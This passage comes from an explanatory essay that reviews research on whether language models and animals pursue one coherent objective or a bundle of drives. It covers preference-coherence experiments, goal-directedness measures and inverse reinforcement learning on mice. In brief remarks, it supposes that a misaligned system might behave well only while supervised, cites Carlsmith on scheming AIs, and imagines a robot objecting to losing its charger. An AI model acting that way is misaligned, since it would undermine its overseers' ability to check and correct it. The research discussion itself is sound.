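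Across the study's 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves never fell. Even infrequent dips can produce a pass rate this low, because one dip anywhere fails the whole curve. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of producing a dip, only 61% of curves would pass. GPT-5.4 Nano's score without reasoning corresponds to about a 20% chance of a dip per move.

Many dips also don't amount to a circle, which requires the win rate to fall from above half to below half. If the fourth step beats a comparison statement 18 times out of 20 and the fifth beats it 17 times, the curve fails, even though the model usually prefers both steps to the statement.

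In the Thurstonian model, a better outcome can win less often than a worse one if its utility varies more. An average advantage of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1 wins 84% of the time, while an average advantage of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5 wins 79% of the time. So some dips in win rate are compatible with the kind of utilities Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

Ajayi and colleagues' less strict measures gave more favourable results. The average fit between each curve and the closest curve without reversals was 0.932, where 1 would be perfect. In about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The strict and less strict results differed most for GLM-4.5 Base, which has had only its initial training on text. Just 10.1% of its curves never fell, but the average fit across all its curves was 0.964.

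When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average, so the dips don't come from confusion about which step is better. A model may therefore consistently prefer a milder recession to a deeper one, but fail to apply this preference when it compares each recession with something else.

The main measure is too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes and a model that ignored the ladders completely would score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but its average curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a clear trend. A flat curve can be reasonable, since saving many lives may be better than every version of a small windfall. A curve that stays near 50% may indicate a gap in the model's preferences. Neither case shows that the model can combine its preferences consistently.

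This makes it harder to say how much reasoning helps. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell, by 17 to 33 percentage points. But it had little effect on Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend in all six models. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from models that settle firmly for or against a comparison statement and stop responding to the steps.

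The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored higher than both, at 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They suggest that this training might make a model's values more coherent.

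Both studies could be right about what they measured, because a model could rank very different outcomes reliably and still fail to distinguish similar ones. Outcomes as different as receiving a parrot and a change in the law are often far apart on a model's scale, so small fluctuations rarely reverse their order. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not be able to distinguish some of them.

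Scores also differed by subject. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would be greater for freedom and religion. That would fit an agent whose motivations came from people with conflicting views, but the evidence is limited because the study had only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

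### One order or a mixture of orders

Both studies average a model's answers over the two orders in which the options can appear. But the order is a cue in the same sense as the lamps, because it doesn't affect what either option is worth. If reversing the order changes a model's ranking, averaging hides the change.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, analyzed the two orders of presentation separately. They asked models which of two situations was morally worse, where each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. They divided the situations into six blocks by severity and compared all 21 pairs of principles in each block. Six blocks, two orders and five models made 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output, so they didn't need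 to ask the same question repeatedly.

They put each set through three tests.

| Test | What the model's probabilities must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One order | There is a ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 50% on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One order, decisively | There is a ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 90% on every pair | 8 of 60 |
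| Mixture of orders | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The first result is much better than chance. Twenty-one pairs allow about 2.1 million patterns of preferences, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so a model that decided each pair by coin toss would pass about once in 400 sets. But 24 sets failed, and a single circle among three principles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) was enough to fail a set. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly model. Ten of its 12 sets formed a ranking, 6 of them decisively. The other four models had two decisive sets among them.

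The mixture test is most relevant to bundles of drives. Suppose each drive has its own consistent ranking, and chance determines which drive is in control on each occasion. If the model judges x worse than y 90% of the time, and y worse than z 90% of the time, then the controlling drive must rank x worst and z best at least 80% of the time, so the model must judge x worse than z at least that often. If it does so only 50% of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain its choices.

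A bundle can pass the mixture test without having one overall order. The three drives in the Condorcet paradox ranked their options p, q, r; q, r, p; and r, p, q. If each drive is in control a third of the time, the agent chooses p over q two thirds of the time, and likewise q over r and r over p. Its usual preferences form a circle, but its choices fit a mixture of three consistent drives. Sets of choices like this fail the first test but pass the mixture test. In Wasson and colleagues' results, however, far fewer sets passed the mixture test than the first test.

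This counts against a simple bundle, in which a drive's chance of taking control is the same for every pair of options. It doesn't count against shard theory's kind of bundle, in which the situation, including the options, activates the drives. Suppose one drive ranks three violations x, y, z, from worst to least bad, and another ranks them z, x, y. Both drives judge x worse than y. If the pair y and z activates the first drive and the pair x and z activates the second, the model judges y worse than z and z worse than x. These judgments form a circle that no mixture allows, even though both drives are consistent.

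A model can also fail the mixture test when it is very close to having one ranking. For example, a model that chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time and x over z 95% of the time fails, because a mixture would require at least 98% for the last pair. Six of GPT-5.2's sets were decisive but only five sets fitted a mixture, so at least one decisive set failed. The 47 sets that failed are therefore not all cases of serious disorder.

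The effect of reversing the options is harder to dismiss. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the reversal changed either the ranking of the principles or the violations of transitivity. This count includes small changes, such as two neighbouring principles trading places, but some changes were large. In one block, Grok ranked harm to people's physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. In 8 of the 30, the order determined whether any single ranking fitted the choices.

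A simple bias could explain some of this without several drives. Suppose a model has one ranking but gives a small bonus to whichever situation comes first. The bonus would reverse its choice only when two situations were nearly tied, and several near ties could make its choices circular. Averaging the results from both orders would remove the bias and recover the ranking. A bonus large enough to turn a ranking almost upside down, as in Grok's case, would have to outweigh many of the differences between the situations.

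Averaging can also produce a ranking when the model has none. Suppose a model judges the first situation in each pair to be worse with these probabilities.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Block 2 | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 55% |

In the first block, the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the second, all three preferences are reversed. Neither block fits a mixture of rankings, but the average of the two blocks fits both a mixture and the single ranking x, y, z.

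Similarly, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all its blocks and both orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as many people do. But none of Gemini's individual sets had fitted a mixture, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

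Some of that mismatch is compatible with a single ranking. Each block describes different situations, so a model with one fixed ranking of all the situations could still rank the principles differently from block to block. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, which may be why the models agreed about the top and bottom of the ranking. But a fixed ranking can't explain any change caused by reversing the order of presentation, because the situations stay the same.

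Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning, because their method reads the probabilities of a model's first word or number. GPT-5.4 became more consistent on the ladders when it reasoned, so reasoning might also make moral choices more orderly, perhaps by helping a model notice that it is answering the same question in a different order. Their experiment did not test this.

### Ranking outcomes and working for them

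An agent's objective should affect more than what it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three areas, the outcomes were about saving the lives of particular groups. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by the usual standard each model had a coherent ranking in each area.

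The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese into English. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which piece of work was better.

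The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is compatible with no effect. Larger gaps in utility didn't raise the win rate, and the result was similar when the models could reason before writing essays.

The models had room to improve, and the judges could detect differences in quality. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the promised outcome the same and added a plea to try hard, the work done with the plea won 76.8% of the time. Work by models told they were "world-class" beat work by models told they were "skilled" 61.2% of the time.

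In these checks, models improved when someone urged them to try harder, so they hadn't already been doing their best. If they had, the failure of the incentives would have been easy to explain. An agent that loses nothing by working hard will do its best for any outcome it wants at all, so its work won't show which outcome it prefers.

Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't believe a sponsor will fund anything. It may also have learned to give users equally good work whatever the stakes, as a conscientious translator would. Such a model could still have real preferences, but how hard it works would depend on its drive to do what users ask.

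Zhou and Ackerman did find one kind of promised outcome that affected the models' work. They promised to fund a harmful cause, which they chose because developers had probably trained the models to avoid it, and compared the models' work with what they produced for a competition that mentioned no cause. After outright refusals were removed, the work for the harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time.

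A model with a bundle of motivations would behave this way if its drive to avoid harm stayed active while it wrote, but the preferences that decide its forced choices did not. However, a single objective might also produce this result. Most of the outcomes in the main experiment involved saving lives, so even the low-ranked ones were mostly good, whereas the harmful causes were bad by ordinary standards. A single objective might respond to the large difference between good and bad causes, but respond too weakly to the difference between two good causes for the experiment to detect it. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models.

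Their results do show that a high score on held-out choices can mislead. When the score is high, the same utilities will probably predict the model's next answer to a question of the same kind, but they may not influence what the model does when it isn't choosing between outcomes.

### Errors that vary

Much of the recent argument about coherence in language models concerns another measure altogether. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. They then defined error-incoherence as

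variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 9 half the time and 11 half the time has no bias and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 1, even though its answers are always closer to 10 than the first model's.

The main experiments used models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

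Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They compared different attempts at the same question or programming task. The attempts with more reasoning or more actions than usual had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the others. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result. But a model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it gets stuck, so the extra reasoning may result from the problem rather than cause it.

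Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

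A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never makes a mistake could have very high error-incoherence if its few mistakes vary, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as very coherent. The post also disputes the claims about size. For Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. It attributes the large bias of the small imitation optimisers to a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

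Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this in a reply written on their behalf. They called the term "coherence" confusing and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", and in their summary they now describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still regard the effect of longer reasoning and action as their most robust finding.

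By this definition, error-incoherence can be high for an agent with a single objective and 0 for an agent without one. A student who wants only to pass an exam may guess differently each time on a question they can't answer, so their errors vary even though their goal stays the same. The robot that leaves its work whenever it hears a radio goes to the kitchen every time if someone repeats the test with the radio on. Its error-incoherence is then 0, although no single function over the outcomes fits its choices both with the radio on and with it off. To detect this, the researchers would have to change the context between attempts, but the measure compares attempts at the same task.

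The tasks are also a weak test for misaligned goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what these tasks required, so training was unlikely to teach the models a wrong goal that would show up as bias. They expect bias to matter more when developers train models on poorly chosen objectives.

A commenter on the critical post distinguished two kinds of coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things towards a task. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Someone who learns the theorems in a textbook without connecting them to anything else they know gains ability but loses relative coherence. The commenter thought that people often develop this way, by taking up new projects that don't have to serve any larger one, and had seen no good argument that more capable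 systems must develop differently.

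## When is it informative to attribute one objective to such a system?

Attributing one objective to an agent is informative only if the attribution could turn out to be wrong. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, some objective function fits whatever the agent does, so no behaviour could count against the attribution. Limiting the descriptions doesn't fully solve the problem, because an observer who infers a goal from behaviour also has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it.

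Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an agent as a reward function, which scores what the agent does, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and captures the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

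The same behaviour can fit many pairs of an objective and a way of acting on it. Suppose a household robot tidies whenever it can. It might want a tidy house and choose the best actions for getting one, want a messy house and choose the worst actions for getting one, or have no objective and follow a rule to tidy. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this doesn't help.

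| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Clear floors are good | picks the plan with the highest score |
| Clear floors are bad | picks the plan with the lowest score |
| Whatever the robot in fact does scores 1, anything else 0 | picks the action with the highest immediate score |
| Everything scores 0 | produces the robot's behaviour regardless of the scores |

A robot that likes clear floors and plans well behaves identically in every situation to one that hates clear floors and always picks the worst plan by its own standard. Watching them for longer therefore won't tell them apart. Choosing the simpler description won't either, because the two descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs.

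Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two pairs are simpler than any reasonable account of a person's goals, because they need only a description of the behaviour. A reasonable account would have to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and an artificial agent might have fewer biases to list, but the argument about opposites applies to any agent.

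They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Assuming that agents usually do better than chance by their own standards would rule out the interpretation that the robot hates clear floors.

How much the result matters depends on why we want to know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and wants to help it. That observer should pick up toys if the robot likes clear floors, but scatter them if it has the opposite goal. If we only want to predict what the robot will do in new situations, it doesn't matter which of the two goals we choose. We can't predict anything new from the last two pairs until someone fills in the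 missing behaviour.

The opposite goals do predict different behavior if the planner changes and the goal stays the same. If developers replace the robot's planner with one that reliably picks the best plan, a robot whose goal is to avoid clear floors will start scattering toys. So forecasts about a more capable successor depend on normative assumptions, even when forecasts about the present robot don't.

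### Three tests of an attribution

An objective we attribute to an agent should predict its choices in contexts we didn't use to find the objective. These contexts have to differ from the ones we used in ways that might matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when that serves those goals, so if we worry about what a system does unsupervised, testing it in additional supervised situations won't help much. The paper also warns that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not the goal.

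The objective should also predict trade-offs when two drives are active at once. Suppose the robot tidies whenever it is alone and fetches tea whenever the floor is clear. Any positive weights on tidying and pleasing fit this behaviour, so we can't predict from it what the robot will do when a guest asks for tea while toys are on the floor. We need to see at least one such conflict to estimate the weights, and others to check the estimate.

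Finally, if we think an internal state encodes the goal, changing that state should change the agent's behaviour to match. The change must affect the goal and not just the agent's information. For example, when Mini and colleagues edited the maze network, they may have stopped it from detecting the cheese instead of weakening its drive to reach it.

To see how the tests work, suppose three agents trade two goods, x and y. The first always values its holdings at 3x + y. The second is the earlier agent that ranks holdings by the product of x and y. The third is the agent with the lamps, which uses 3x + y under lamp A and x + 3y under lamp B. Someone offers each agent one unit of x for two units of y.

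| | Holds (2, 8), lamp A | Holds (4, 4), lamp A | Holds (2, 8), lamp B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| State-dependent weights | accepts | refuses | accepts |
| Cue-dependent weights | accepts | accepts | refuses |

The objective 3x + y fits the choices of all three agents in the first column, but across all the columns it fits only the agent with fixed weights. The agent with state-dependent weights also has one objective, the product of x and y, which predicts all three of its choices. For the agent with cue-dependent weights, no function of the holdings alone predicts its choices under both lamps, but 3x + y predicts them whenever lamp A is lit.

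The remaining objectives also predict new trade-offs. Starting with two units of x and eight of y, the agent with fixed weights should refuse to give up four units of y for one of x, because its total would fall from 14 to 13. The agent that multiplies should refuse to give up even three, because its product would fall from 16 to 15.

The lamp agent's choices under one lamp at a time don't show what it will choose when both are lit. Suppose it can have (7, 1), (5, 5) or (1, 7). The function for lamp A scores these 22, 20 and 10, and the function for lamp B scores them 10, 20 and 22. If the agent adds the two functions, it will pick (5, 5), with a total of 40 against 32 for each of the others. If it uses only one function, it will pick (7, 1) with lamp A's or (1, 7) with lamp B's.

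A researcher can also distinguish the agents by changing their internals. If the researcher changes the stored 3 to 1 in the agent with fixed weights, that agent should refuse the original offer at (2, 8) under either lamp. In the agent with the lamps, the same change to the function for lamp A should affect choices only when lamp A is lit. The agent that multiplies has no stored weight to change, but the researcher could alter its record of what it has. If it holds (4, 4) and the record shows (2, 8), it should accept the offer it would otherwise refuse. Its goal stays the same, and attributing that goal to it correctly predicts the effect of the false belief.

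### Mice that switch between water and home

Researchers who study animals also have to decide whether one goal or several best explain behaviour. One method they use is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an agent's movements and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Standard versions assume that the reward function never changes. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let it change over time. Their model has several "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in a maze. The total reward for place s at time t is

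α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

where uᵢ(s) is the reward on map i and αᵢ(t) is that map's weight. This is the weighted-sum model of a bundle with time as the context, except that the weights can only change gradually.

The data came from an earlier experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which two groups of ten mice explored a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one passage, while the other was not short of water and had no port in its maze. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. They fitted the model to 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

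Testing on held-out data allows a fair comparison between a one-goal model and a more flexible model with several goals. Extra flexibility nearly always improves the fit to the data used to build a model, but it improves predictions of new data only if it captures a real pattern. Researchers usually score a model by the average log probability it assigned to the choices the animal made.

For example, a mouse might head for water half the time and for home the other half. A one-goal model that gives each direction 50% scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. A switching model that gives 90% to the direction it expects, and is right nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. Scores closer to zero are better, so the switching model predicts the mouse's direction better.

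For the thirsty mice, two goal maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and the other with a high reward at home. The water map had more weight at first, but home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map that drew them into the maze. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trips much better than two standard methods with fixed rewards.

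The design probably favoured the changing weights somewhat. Selecting similar trips made it easier for one time course to fit them all. The researchers also used the held-out trips to choose the number of maps and other settings, so these trips weren't a fully independent test.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, criticised the need for similar trips. Their method divides a long recording into stretches with different goals. The chance of switching goals depends on the current goal and the animal's location, and the reward can depend on where the animal has recently been. They report that versions without this dependence on history did worse.

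Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead used a small neural network that summarises the trip so far and assigns weights to the possible goals. They tested it on 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long. With three goals, which they identified as water, home and exploration, their method scored −0.65 on held-out data, and Ke and colleagues' method scored −0.73. They also varied the number of goals. The last row of the table converts each score into a typical probability for the mouse's actual move, assuming natural logarithms.

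| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Typical probability | 42% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 58% | 59% |

These scores may be biased toward models with more goals. The network that weighs the goals receives the mouse's current move as well as its location, so it may be able to favor whichever goal fits the move it should predict. Even if the mouse turned left or right at random, a model with the goals "turn left" and "turn right" could give every turn a probability of 100% if its network received that turn as input. A fair test would give the network only information from before the move. Sheng and colleagues say the gains level off from four goals, but the score keeps rising. They chose three partly because three goals fit what is known about the task.

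Even if the switching model did better in a fair test, that wouldn't show that a mouse lacks a single objective. The fixed-reward models that Ashwood and colleagues' model outperformed assign an unchanging reward to each place. But the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, and a mouse that has just drunk is less thirsty. So a mouse with one unchanging objective, in which water matters more the thirstier it is, would also go to the port and then leave, much as the agent that multiplies x and y changes its trades when its holdings change. A better comparison would be a single-objective model that includes thirst and the time since the last drink.

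Comparing the two groups of mice can't show whether needs or cues drive the switch, because the groups differed both in thirst and in whether the maze had a water port. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), which analysed the same experiment, calls the thirsty mice's two modes "thirsty" and "tired". These names are plausible, but the analysis shows only that two reward functions fit the mice's movements. Researchers could test whether thirst drives the switch by giving some thirsty mice a drink just before they enter the same maze. If thirst sets the weights, these mice should turn for home sooner. If entering the maze triggers the search for water, their trips should look much the same as before.

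Switching can also come from the steps of a single plan. Sheng and colleagues applied their model to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and found four modes: moving towards or away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. Someone who uses the arm to move a cup may go through all four for one purpose. Describing each mode by its own reward function can be useful, but it doesn't mean the person has four independent goals.

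### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal, given as a utility function, predicts an agent's behaviour, rather than asking which goal the agent has. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

1. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This produces a family of predictions, one for each level of competence.
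2. Choose the member of the family that best predicts what the agent actually does.
3. Take the average log probability that this prediction gives to the agent's choices, and subtract the log probability from random guessing.

For one decision with n options, the score is the highest value, over the family, of

E[ln p(choice)] − ln(1/n).

For several decisions, the terms are added together.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction in the family assigns 80% probability to moving towards the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

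A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the measure gives a goal and its opposite the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance. That change would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves. The class has to be limited, because if it included functions of the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts randomly would get the maximum score.

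The choice of variables also matters for a bundle of drives. Suppose an agent picks x whenever lamp A is lit and y whenever lamp B is lit, and lamp A is lit 80% of the time. If the utility function can depend only on which good the agent gets, the best prediction is that it picks x 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five. If the function can also depend on the lamp, the agent scores 0.69. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.19 whether an agent pursues one goal unreliably or switches reliably between two, but we can tell that the lamp matters by comparing the scores with and without it as a variable.

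A high score also doesn't show that the agent values something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. For example, if the robot can affect its owner's approval only through the state of the floor, it will score at least as high for the floor as for approval, even if it tidies only to get approval.

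One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the agent's behaviour became more random, its score fell towards zero. When the goal was enlarged to include more squares, the score for that goal also fell, because reaching it became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the enlarged goal did.

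### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always divide the possible goals more finely. They also point out that MacDermott and colleagues model one agent at a time. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away, the other has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Calculating what each mouse should do soon becomes impractical.

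They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't remove the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another network to identify each one's task from its raw weights. That network did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

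The experiment is weak evidence that the goals can't be found. Networks can store the same solution in many arrangements of weights, so a method that reads raw weights may miss a pattern that would show up in the networks' activity. Researchers can also test one system by changing its internal state, even if other systems store their goals differently. Mini and colleagues redirected their maze network without knowing how any other network represents cheese.

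The argument about fine distinctions is stronger, but we can test many of the distinctions. If we offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first, the candidate goals predict different choices. If two descriptions predict the same choices in every situation we care about, our forecast doesn't depend on which we use. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that the list of distinctions never ends, and that our purposes determine which ones we test. This seems right, but two observers who agree on the variables, the situations and the model of behaviour should still calculate the same score for the same agent, which is a more modest kind of objectivity.

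MacDermott and colleagues already accept much of this. They describe a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about an agent's goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may mean the observer has left out the relevant variable. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### Objectives that hold within limits

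Attributing an objective can also be a matter of degree. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so one could in principle replace the goal without changing the machinery. In a messy system, the two are mixed together, for example in a collection of heuristics that favor different actions.

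This distinction concerns a system's internal mechanism, while MEG concerns its behaviour, so a messy system's choices can be easier to fit with one function than a cleaner system's. The robot with three rules in a fixed order is messy because it has no separate goal to replace, but one function predicts its choices perfectly. The robot with a planner and a stored goal is cleaner, but the radio makes its choices harder to fit. Changing an internal state is the most direct test of how clean a system is. Replacing the stored goal in a clean system should redirect the agent in every context without making it less competent, whereas the same kind of edit to a messy system may change only some of its habits.

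An objective can also be accurate within a limited range of contexts. "This agent maximises 3x + y while lamp A is lit" is useful because it predicts choices at holdings we haven't seen, and we can check in advance whether lamp A is lit. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models may have a limited range too, since they predicted the models' forced choices well but not how hard the models worked.

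If a forecast ignores these limits, its errors can build up. An observer who has only seen the agent under lamp A will expect it to maximise 3x + y, so they won't foresee the trades under lamp B that leave it worse off by that standard. Each round of offers takes the agent further from the forecast, whereas random mistakes in both directions would tend to cancel out. The observer would also miss that whoever controls the lamps can steer the agent.

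Sheng and colleagues' experiments include a simulated agent whose true goals are known. It heads for one corner of a grid but sometimes gives up and heads for the opposite corner. Each barrier it meets raises its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. A one-goal model recovered the original goal about as well as their two-goal model, with an error of 2.06 compared with 2.40. The one-goal model was worse at recovering the goal the agent adopted after giving up, with an error of 6.74 compared with 5.60. In this case, attributing one goal to the agent was a reasonable way to describe what it usually pursued, but was less accurate once setbacks had led it to switch.

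A single objective can still give the right forecast when all the drives favour the same thing. The agent with the lamps will accept a free unit of either good whichever lamp is lit. The household robot needs a charged battery both to tidy and to please its guests. An observer who doesn't know which drive will be stronger tomorrow can expect the robot to object if someone takes away its charger, provided it plans far enough ahead to see the consequences.
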